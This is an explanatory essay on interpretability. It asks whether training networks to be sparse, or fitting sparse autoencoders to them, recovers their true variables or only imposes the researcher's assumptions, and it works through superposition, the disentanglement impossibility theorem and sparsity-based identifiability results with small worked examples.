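# Can training a network to be sparsely decomposable recover its true variables, or does it only impose ours?

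## What would count as a network's true variables

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, one for each of the layer's units, or neurons. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, which are the numbers that connect one layer to the next. Nobody decides what the activations stand for, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what each one means, if it means anything.

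Much of that research relies on sparsity. Researchers describe each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, hoping that each entry stands for something recognisable. Some groups have gone further and trained the network itself under a penalty or constraint that keeps most of its activations, or most of its weights, at zero. This is called sparse training, and an ordinary network trained without such a constraint is called dense. Sparsely trained networks can be much easier to take apart. It is less clear whether the parts reflect the world that produced the data, also exist in dense networks, or exist only in the network that had to satisfy the constraint.

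### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three ways to tighten it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as valid a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has learned but biologists have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, which counts the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

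Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. Write h for a layer's activations, w₁, w₂ and so on for the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on for how strongly each feature is present. Then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Nothing in this sum limits the number of features to the number of neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to draw: three features in a layer with two neurons. Let the three directions point 120 degrees apart,

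w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, then h = t·w₁. We read the features back by taking the inner product of h with each direction and replacing any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, which become t, 0 and 0 after the ReLU, so the readout is exact at any strength. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout finds the right two features but at half their strength. If all three features are present equally, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no method can tell this input from one with no features.

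This arrangement is called superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. It reduces error when features seldom occur together. Suppose one neuron stores two features, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, and each is present independently with probability p. The readout is wrong on both features when they occur together, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped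 the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Superposition also explains why single neurons are so hard to interpret. In the three-feature example, the first neuron's activation is f₁ − ½(f₂ + f₃) and the second's is (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃), and neither is the value of any one feature. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they can arise even when every feature could have had its own neuron. If two features lie at right angles, one per neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The features still don't interfere, and rotating them back gives each neuron a single feature again. *Understanding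 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to work out the directions from a large sample of activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

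z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary. One entry of the dictionary, together with its activation in z, is a latent. (The neutral word is useful, because whether latents correspond to the network's features is the thing in doubt.) Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ.

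Two common measures of sparsity are L0, which counts the nonzero entries of a list, and L1, written ‖z‖₁, which adds up their absolute values. For z = (3, 0, 0, 1), L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. L0 is closer to what people mean by "few active latents", but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient-based training no direction, and L1 is used instead. Because L1 also penalizes how strongly each latent is active, latents come out weaker than they should. An SAE could also shrink z and lengthen the columns of D to match, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of each column of D. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

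The method yields latents that people can interpret, even at scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million entries to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They conceded that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents captured the model's computation.

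That gap comes from the loss, which depends only on h and not on what the network later does with h. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth" features, and they aim to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for each feature. But an SAE will return a dictionary whether or not that assumption holds, and the researcher chooses the dictionary's size and λ.

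### Describing a network and changing it

Training an SAE of this kind adjusts the SAE's own parameters and keeps the network's weights θ fixed. The network therefore computes exactly what it computed before, even though the SAE's dictionary may be misleading.

Sparse training is a different operation. It looks for weights θ that make

task loss(θ) + λ · sparsity term(θ)

small, so the network itself moves to satisfy the term. The term may act on activations or on weights, and it may be a hard limit instead of a penalty. In one version, *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, the SAE's loss joins the network's own, so that the two train together. There is an intermediate case as well. The method in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) begins with a finished SAE and makes a small adjustment to the language model, so that its predictions with the SAE inserted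 come closer to its original ones. Here the dictionary stays fixed and the network moves towards it.

When a sparse dictionary fits a frozen network well, the fit is at least some evidence about the network as it was. A good fit to a network trained to be sparse can't be interpreted the same way, because the training objective rewarded it.

### Three meanings of "true variables"

A toy task separates the possible meanings of "true variables". A network receives two coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two different networks, each with two hidden units, can do this.

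The dense network computes u₁ = ReLU(a + b) and u₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs u₁ − 2u₂. The sparse network computes v₁ = ReLU(a − b) and v₂ = ReLU(b − a), and outputs v₁ + v₂.

| a, b | Dense: u₁, u₂ | Sparse: v₁, v₂ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks perform the task perfectly. The dense network averages one active unit and the sparse network 0.5, so a penalty on the number of active units would favour the sparse solution.

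Three different sets of variables can each correctly be called the true ones here. The first contains the factors that generated the data, the two coins a and b. The second contains the variables that the dense network uses, which are how many coins show 1 and whether both do. The third contains the variables that the sparsely trained network uses, which are "a without b" and "b without a".

The sparse network has a unit for "a without b", and the dense one does not. Someone who finds that unit has recovered something real, since the unit exists and the output depends on it, but it exists because a penalty favoured it. A researcher can therefore both impose an organisation on a network through training and recover that organisation accurately. It remains unclear what the recovered variables tell us about anything else.

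Even without sparse training, a network's own variables can differ from the factors that generated its data. If two factors nearly always occur together, a network may store them as one. A dictionary with a single entry for the pair then appears to describe the network correctly even though it doesn't match the list of factors. Shi and colleagues conclude that the target must be specified before such an entry can be called a recovery error. Imposing sparsity might help recover the generating factors if the world is sparse in the way the penalty assumes. Some such assumption is needed because, by a known impossibility theorem, unlabelled observations alone do not determine the factors.

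Elhage and colleagues conjectured that ordinary networks are noisy simulations of larger, much sparser ones. This is the main reason to expect sparse training to reveal a dense network's variables. If they are right, a wide network trained to be sparse might contain the same variables as its dense counterpart, but represent them separately instead of overlapping. However, training could also find a different algorithm, as in the coin example, and still produce a sparse network with clean units and good performance. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires comparing the sparse network directly with a dense one.

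### What evidence bears on which meaning

Showing that a network has recovered the factors that generated the data requires either artificial data with planted features or a theorem that derives recovery from stated assumptions. The learned variables must match the known ones, apart from trivial differences of order and scale. Experiments on the network's internals cannot settle this, because they show what the network uses rather than what produced the data.

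Interventions on a network, dense or sparse, are the strongest evidence about its variables. They often test a claim about a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The basic intervention is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average to see what changes. Setting u₂ to zero in the dense network makes the answer wrong only when both coins show 1, where the output becomes 2. Setting v₂ to zero in the sparse network makes it wrong only when a = 0 and b = 1. The result also depends on the replacement value. Holding u₂ at its average of ¼ makes the dense network get all four cases wrong, so the unit looks important even on inputs where its activation was zero.

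Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, not only what it outputs. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary (ablating it destroys the behaviour) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated or replaced by activations from another input). This standard is useful but weaker than the definition, because a circuit can be sufficient on the test examples and still leave out edge cases or a redundant pathway.

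Shi and colleagues ask for more at the top of their six-level scale of claims. The lowest level requires only that the activations carry some information about a feature. The next four require, in order, accurate readout, identification of the direction itself, substitution of a reconstruction without a change in behaviour, and a causal effect through the claimed route. The highest level requires an account to predict the results of changes that nobody used in fitting it. In the coin example, the "a without b" explanation gets all four of the dense network's outputs right but fails this test, because at a = b = ½ it predicts 0 while the dense network outputs 1.

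A tidy circuit in a sparse network can pass all of these tests and still be evidence only about that network. To extend the conclusion to a dense network, someone has to map the sparse network's variables onto the dense network's activations, and check that changing a variable there has the effect expected from the sparse circuit. Even then, there may be no single final answer. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers studying small networks trained on group operations (a kind of generalised arithmetic) proposed one explanation, then a rival one, then a third according to which both were incomplete.

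### Capability cost

Sparse training usually makes a network worse at its task, and we can measure how much worse in two ways. The loss gap at equal training is the sparse network's loss minus the dense network's loss when both are trained with the same data and compute. The compute ratio at equal loss is how many times more computation the sparse network needs to match the dense network's loss.

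The loss gap at equal training and the ratio of compute needed to reach equal loss can leave very different impressions. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1 for both kinds of network, and that the sparse network is 0.3 worse at equal training. It then needs three extra doublings, or eight times the compute, to catch up. If the sparse network's loss levels off before it reaches the dense network's, no amount of compute closes the gap and the ratio has no finite value. An SAE fitted to a frozen network doesn't reduce capability by either measure, because its reconstruction error is a flaw in the description and doesn't change how the network performs.

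If a sparse network performs much worse than a dense one, the dense network is presumably doing something that the sparse one is not, and a description of the sparse network will miss it. But sparse networks can also be harder to train, so some of the gap may reflect poor optimisation. Even when there is no gap, the two networks may use different variables. Both coin networks solve the task perfectly with two hidden units each, but they have no hidden variable in common.

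## Why observations alone do not fix the variables

In the coin task, we knew the generating factors because we had invented them. A researcher who has only a set of photographs or a sample of activations must infer the factors from the data. Machine learning researchers call this problem disentanglement. The goal is to find a representation with one coordinate for each underlying factor, so that changing one factor changes only its own coordinate.

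In the usual model of the data, the factors z₁, z₂ and so on first take random values, which then produce an observation x, such as an image. The researcher sees many unlabeled examples of x and looks for a function of x whose coordinates match the factors, up to order and scale.

### A pair of variables and its rotation

Suppose that each image shows a single disc, whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently. Each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that zero stands for average size or brightness. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

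y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A high y₁ means the disc is large for its brightness, and a high y₂ means it is large and bright. A disc with (z₁, z₂) = (1, 0) has (y₁, y₂) = (0.71, 0.71), and one with (1, 1) has (0, 1.41). The discs differ only in brightness, but they differ in both new coordinates.

The new pair has the same distribution as the old one. Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which means they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The density also shows that the distribution is the same. The original pair has density exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation does not change that distance. For example, the points (1, 1) and (0, 1.41) both have a density of 0.059.

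We can therefore build two generators. One samples a size and a brightness and paints the disc. The other samples y₁ and y₂, rotates them back by 45 degrees, and paints the disc with the resulting size and brightness. Both produce the same images with the same frequencies, so we cannot determine from any number of images which generator made them. Our sense that size and brightness are the more natural pair does not come from the images.

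Statisticians have long known that rotating the factors in a factor model doesn't change how well it fits the data. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes that they often use rotation methods to select a simpler and more interpretable representation among equivalent ones. The fit therefore can't show that the chosen representation is correct.

This problem would be fairly minor if it affected only Gaussian variables, which is nearly the case when observations are linear mixtures of the factors. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the standard result that a linear mixture of independent factors determines them up to order and scale if they are non-Gaussian, but not if two of them are Gaussian. Two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 show why non-Gaussian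 factors can be recovered. Their joint values fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. When the rotated variable y₂ is at its maximum of 1.41, the other, y₁, has to be 0, but when y₂ is 0, y₁ can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. The rotated variables are no longer independent, which distinguishes them from the original pair.

### The impossibility theorem

This solution fails once the mixing can be nonlinear, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem assumes at least two independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…, but does not restrict how the factors produce observations. It shows that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every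 factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point).

The proof builds f by converting the factors to Gaussians, rotating them and converting back:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, the probability of a value at or below it. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever distribution the factor had.
2. Replace each percentile by the number that has that percentile in the standard Gaussian distribution. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
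3. Multiply by a rotation (or reflection) matrix A that has no zero entries. The result is again a set of independent standard Gaussians, as with the disc, but each one now mixes all the factors.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time. This restores the original distribution and keeps the mixing.

The plain rotation failed on uniform factors, so we try f on them. We use factors that run from 0 to 1, so that each value is its own percentile, and start from (0.84, 0.50). Step 2 gives (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76). If we start from (0.84, 0.84) instead, we get (1, 1), then (0, 1.41), then (0.50, 0.92). Both coordinates moved, although we changed only the second factor. The new pair is still independent and uniform because f maps the square onto itself, whereas the plain rotation mapped it onto a diamond.

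Every step except the rotation acts on one coordinate at a time, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ times a nonzero factor. Infinitely many matrices work, so there are infinitely many such functions.

Suppose a method finds a representation that perfectly disentangles z. Another generator, with factors f(z), produces the same observations with the same probabilities, but the representation completely entangles those factors. Because the method has only the observations, it can't tell which generator produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this result holds even with infinite data, where simple supervised methods would converge on the right answer.

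*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the idea behind the 2019 theorem to a construction that Darmois published in 1952, and treats the theorem as a slight variation on it. For example, the first variable could be a person's height, and the second their weight percentile among people of the same height, which is independent of height by construction. The same construction works if the first variable is height plus weight, or almost any other function of the data, so independence alone rules out very few choices of variables.

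### Twelve thousand trained models

Because a theorem about arbitrary generators might not matter much for ordinary images, Locatello and colleagues tested the leading methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of that code. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on codes that depart from a standard Gaussian distribution. The β-VAE multiplies that penalty by β. Other variants, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on statistical dependence between the coordinates.

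The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. (The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.) The datasets were small, mostly synthetic images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. The models never saw the factor labels, but the researchers used them after training to grade each model on six measures of disentanglement.

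They then measured how much of the variation in these grades the settings explained. The method alone explained 37% on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor regularisation strength often beat one with an unlucky seed and a good regularisation strength.

The averages combine very different results. On one measure, the choice of method explained 1% of the variation for a dataset of cars and 89% for a dataset with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The percentages also depend on which strengths the researchers tried. They fixed six values per method in advance and acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values. All the networks were convolutional and all the factors were independent, so the figures don't apply directly to language models.

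The researchers found no way to spot unlucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the training objective and the measured dependence between coordinates had no consistent relation to the grades. Reusing settings that had done well on another dataset helped only a little. On the same measure, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one about 59% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the study, added a dataset of real images of a robotic arm, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models, and reported the same 37% and 59%.

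The measures used to grade disentanglement also have problems. In the extended study, two models look about equally disentangled, but one measure gives them 0.66 and 0.33, while another reverses the order with 0.77 and 0.94. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial representations of known quality and found that every common measure fails in some ordinary setting. When the factors were strongly correlated, one measure gave up to 0.97 out of 1 to representations that mixed them. Another gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine out of ten factors.

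Joshi and colleagues' running example also shows that the list of true factors can be a matter of choice. A resistor's temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, but two physical laws connect them, so only two can vary freely. A representation of temperature and current alone is therefore as complete as one with all four. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the task.

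### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but Locatello and colleagues say disentanglement may still be possible in practice if real data have structure that a method can exploit. Such a method needs an inductive bias, which is anything that leads it to select one solution among those that fit equally well. The bias must also suit the data, or the method will select the wrong solution. The researchers ask that future work state its inductive biases and any implicit supervision explicitly.

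The theorem is limited in other ways too. Because f is invertible, an entangled representation loses no information, and someone with labels could learn to untangle it. The proof also requires factors that have a density, so it doesn't cover a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs. Sparsity-based identifiability theorems rely on this exception. Finally, the theorem concerns the factors behind the observations rather than the variables inside a network, whose weights and units a researcher can inspect and change. An SAE doesn't use this access, since it learns only from a sample of activations.

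β-VAEs often separate the factors on standard benchmarks, so some bias must already be at work in VAEs. Their usual objective gives no obvious reason for this. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) showed that, with a standard Gaussian as the target distribution, the objective has the same value for every rotation of the code, which is the same problem as with the disc.

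Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute the success of β-VAEs to the implementers' choice, made for convenience, to give each coordinate of the code its own independent noise. With this noise, rotations of the code no longer fit equally well, and the coordinates line up with the directions in which the images vary most locally. In the standard benchmarks, those directions happen to match the factors that generated the images.

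To test this, they altered every image slightly so that the directions no longer matched, without changing the factors. They scored the models by how much more the best coordinate reveals about a factor than the second-best one does. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.06 on this measure. On a benchmark of simple three-dimensional scenes, the alteration lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, while random noise of the same size left it at 0.66. The alteration also didn't lower the score of a method outside the VAE family that relies on the order of images in time, which was 0.44 before and 0.47 after.

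The same experiment included SlowVAE, a model that assumes the factors change sparsely over time. Although SlowVAE came with a proof that its factors are identifiable, its grade fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that it relied more on the local structure of the images than on sparsity. A model's success can therefore come mostly from something other than its sparsity assumption, even when the model has an identifiability proof.

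Other researchers have looked for better assumptions. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that a small change in one factor always alters the observation in a direction at right angles to the effect of any other factor. With a further technical condition, they prove that independent factors are recoverable if at most one is Gaussian. They present this result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because their assumptions exclude most of the generators the theorem allows. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also derives recovery from how factors act on the data, without statistical assumptions about the factors.

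They also treat dependent factors, for which they add the assumption that every combination of factor values can occur. Their example is the position of a ball on a field, which we can describe by two rectangular coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Both descriptions satisfy the right-angle condition. On a rectangular field, only the rectangular coordinates can take every combination of values, so the added assumption favours them. On a curved stretch of running track, it would favour distance and angle.

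### Sparsity as a bias

A preference for few active variables is the same kind of inductive bias. Mathieu and colleagues treat independence and sparsity as structures that a modeller can impose on a representation, and call the choice between them "inherently subjective". An SAE can only use sums of directions, which excludes most of the nonlinear functions in the theorem but still leaves alternative decompositions.

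Suppose a room has a lamp and a door. Let s₁ be 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and let s₂ be 1 when the door is open and −1 when it is closed. All four combinations are equally common. Rotating by 45 degrees as before gives t₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

| Lamp and door | s₁, s₂ | t₁, t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| On, open | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| On, closed | 1, −1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Off, open | −1, 1 | −1.41, 0 |
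| Off, closed | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |

Both descriptions are complete, and each is a sum of two directions. In every row, the original pair has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2, while the rotated pair has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41, so a sparsity penalty selects the rotated pair. A penalty on dependence selects the original pair, the lamp and the door, because the rotated variables are dependent, with t₁ nonzero exactly when t₂ is zero. Each pair has the lowest possible value of the penalty that selects it.

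Which pair generated the data depends on how the room works. If one person flips a coin to set the lamp and another flips a coin to set the door, the generating factors are the lamp and the door, and the sparse description doesn't identify them. Suppose instead the room has two levers, and each day someone picks one at random and pushes it up or down. One lever makes the lamp and door agree (on and open, or off and closed), and the other makes them differ. The sparse description is then correct. The two rooms produce identical records, so a method with a sparsity penalty returns the levers for both, with the same low L0. That L0 therefore can't be evidence that the levers exist.

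We can learn something from how much the best rotation lowers the average L1. With the Gaussian disc, the average is 1.60 for every pair of axes, so no rotation lowers it. With the lamp and door, the best rotation lowers it from 2 to 1.41. A large drop shows that the data can be described sparsely, but not that it arose that way. After sparse training, even a large drop is weak evidence about a dense network, because the training rewarded it.

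Reducing a penalised quantity may not reduce even closely related ones. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the coordinates of a VAE's sampled code less dependent on each other, as intended. But in practice researchers use the mean of the code as the representation, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE the coordinates of the mean became more dependent as regularisation increased. Only the method that directly penalised correlations in the mean kept this dependence consistently low.

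*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that different SAEs make different assumptions about concepts, and compares this argument to the one about disentanglement. In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates from the rest. An SAE that keeps the k largest entries uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Concepts in language models don't all fit either pattern. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, while some other concepts need only one direction. In tests ranging from toy data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that each kind of SAE missed concepts that broke its assumptions. They then designed an SAE to handle curved boundaries and concepts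 of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

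## When sparsity does fix them: the theorems and their assumptions

In the lamp and door example, a sparsity penalty selected the wrong variables when coin flips set the lamp and the door. Both factors were always active, so the true code had an L1 norm of 2 and the rotated code had 1.41. The result reverses if only one factor is active at a time. The true code is then (1, 0) or (0, 1), possibly with a minus sign, and its L1 norm is 1. A 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which still has an L1 norm of 1.41, so the same penalty now selects the true variables.

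Most data fall between these extremes. Suppose both factors are active in a share q of the inputs that have any activity, and only one is active in the rest. The true code then has an average penalty of 1 + q, while the rotated code has a penalty of 1.41 whatever q is. No other angle gives a lower penalty than the better of these two, so the true code minimizes the penalty when q is below 0.41. If the factors switch on independently, q is below 0.41 when each is active on fewer than 59% of inputs.

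That condition is easy to meet, but it applies only to two orthogonal factors of equal strength. Theorems for harder settings need stronger assumptions and differ in what must be sparse.

### Sparse links through time

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or recorded actions. The factors can all be active at every moment. In the paper's example, a remote control steers a robot that shares a scene with a tree and a ball. The factors are the horizontal positions of the three objects, and the learner sees only the images and the commands. The tree's position depends on its own previous position. The robot's position depends on the command, its own previous position and the tree's, because the tree may block it. The ball's position depends on the previous positions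 of all three objects. In total, there are six links among the objects.

An entangled description needs more links. Suppose a model replaces the tree's position with u, the sum of the tree's and the ball's positions. The next value of u depends on all three objects. The robot's and the ball's next positions also depend on all three, because the model can get the tree's position only by subtracting the ball's from u. The number of links rises from six to nine, so a penalty on that number favours the original description.

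The theorem generalises this in four steps, which are easiest to state for Gaussian factors with a fixed variance:

1. A model that reproduces the distribution of the images recovers the factors up to a linear transformation, provided that past states and actions move the factors in enough different ways.
2. If the strengths of these influences also vary enough, the learned links include a relabelled copy of the true ones. This assumption rules out coincidences in which two influences always cancel and a link disappears.
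3. If the learned model has no more links than the true one, the two sets of links match exactly. The sparsity penalty is there to meet this condition.
4. If the links single out every factor, each learned coordinate is a shifted and rescaled copy of one factor.

In the example, the links single out every factor. Only the tree affects the tree, the ball affects only itself, and the robot is the only object that both affects the robot and responds to it. The last step fails when two objects constantly push each other and share all their other links. Commands that act on each of them separately would solve this.

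In simulations with ten factors, Lachapelle and colleagues found that the right amount of regularisation improved recovery. It usually still helped, though less, when they broke one of the assumptions. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because the learner receives the order of the observations in time, or the action that preceded each one, as well as the unlabelled observations. An SAE trained on shuffled activations receives neither the order nor the actions.

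### Sparse influence on the observations

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) uses neither time nor actions. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the recovery of independent sources from mixtures of them. The paper assumes that each observed variable depends on only a few sources. In one of its examples, a film crew records wild animals. The animals are the sources, and the microphone recordings are the observed variables. The condition, called structural sparsity, is that for every animal there is some set of microphones for which that animal is the only one they all record.

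Three animals and three microphones can meet it. Let the first microphone pick up animals 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, and the third 1 and 3, all at equal volume:

x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ + s₃, x₃ = s₁ + s₃

There are six connections. If we rotate animals 1 and 2 by 45 degrees, x₁ depends on one of the new sources, but x₂ and x₃ each depend on three, for a total of seven connections. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the structure is sparse in this sense, and the learned model has no more connections than the true one, then each learned source is an invertible function of a single true source. The sources must be independent and equal in number to the observed variables, and the mixing must be smooth and invertible. The sources can have any distribution, even Gaussian.

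A further assumption about how the connections vary does more work than it may seem to. With Gaussian sources, the three microphone signals have exactly the same distribution under this alternative:

x₁ = 1.41y₁, x₂ = 0.71y₁ + 1.22y₂, x₃ = 0.71y₁ + 0.41y₂ + 1.15y₃

In both descriptions, each signal has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1. Both also have six connections, so counting connections does not distinguish them. The proposition for linear Gaussian mixtures excludes the alternative only by making an extra assumption about the estimated mixing, which in effect forbids exact cancellations. For nonlinear mixtures, Zheng and colleagues expect the corresponding assumption to hold almost always, because a cancellation at one volume would not occur at others.

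They also describe cases in which structural sparsity fails. If the crew places its microphones too close together, every microphone picks up nearly every animal. A simple process can also be dense. For example, rays of sunlight all act in nearly the same way, but countless rays contribute to every shadow.

These two theorems concern sparse connections, so they don't support a penalty on how many units are active. A penalty on a network's weights doesn't quite match them either, because the sparse connections run from the sources to the observations, while the network has to recover the sources from the observations. In the microphone example, s₁ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/2, and the formulas for the other two animals also need all three microphones, so the network needs nine connections to invert a system with six. The experiments in Zheng and colleagues' paper penalise the derivatives of the inverse,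 although the theorem counts connections in the forward direction.

### Few active factors and the spark condition

SAEs rely on another kind of sparsity, in which only a few factors are active in each observation. The relevant result from signal processing uses the spark of a set of directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them, with no zero weights, equals zero). Three directions 120 degrees apart have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero.

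If the spark is greater than 2k, every activation vector has at most one code with k or fewer active entries. If two such codes gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and produce zero activation. Some set of 2k or fewer directions would then be dependent, contrary to the assumption. With the three directions, codes with one active entry are unique, but codes with two need not be, since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃.

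In a layer with d neurons, any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and the guarantee covers at most d/2 active factors. It also applies only when the directions are known. Someone who has only activations must find both the directions and the codes.

### What a classifier recovers

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn from labels, which provide information that is unavailable in the setting of the impossibility theorem. In its model, factors z produce an input through an invertible function, and the label's probabilities are softmax(W\*z). The matrix W\* turns the factors into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A network with m neurons in its last hidden layer maps the input to activations h(z) and predicts softmax(Uh(z)). The theorems' conclusions depend on how m compares with n′, the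 number of independent combinations of factors that the label depends on. All the theorems describe the best possible network under the usual classification loss, with unlimited data.

If m is at least n′, the network can match the true probabilities exactly, so the best network does. For any two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then agree:

(u₁ − u₂) · h(z) = (w₁ − w₂) · z

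where u₁, u₂ and w₁, w₂ are the two labels' rows of U and W\*. The right-hand side is linear in the factors, so the part of h that affects the output must be linear too. The network has undone the nonlinear process that produced its inputs. But h can still be any invertible linear mixture, so a neuron may respond to several factors.

If m is smaller than n′, recovery up to a linear transformation generically fails. A linear encoder must lose at least one direction in factor space that affects the label's probabilities. Zhou and Klindt prove that such an encoder could be optimal only if every label had the same readout weights. But the network would then give all labels equal probability on every input, and a small linear adjustment would lower the loss, so the encoder can't be optimal. In simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 neurons,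 and both reached nearly zero loss at 8 and 10.

Removing the linear mixing takes further assumptions. Zhou and Klindt assume that m, n′ and the number of factors are all equal, that the network's activations are non-negative, and that within each class the factors are independent, non-negative and exponentially distributed, so that small values are the most common. They prove that among the networks that classify perfectly and have a given amount of variance within classes, the one with the least energy (mean squared activation) has neurons that are each a rescaled copy of one factor.

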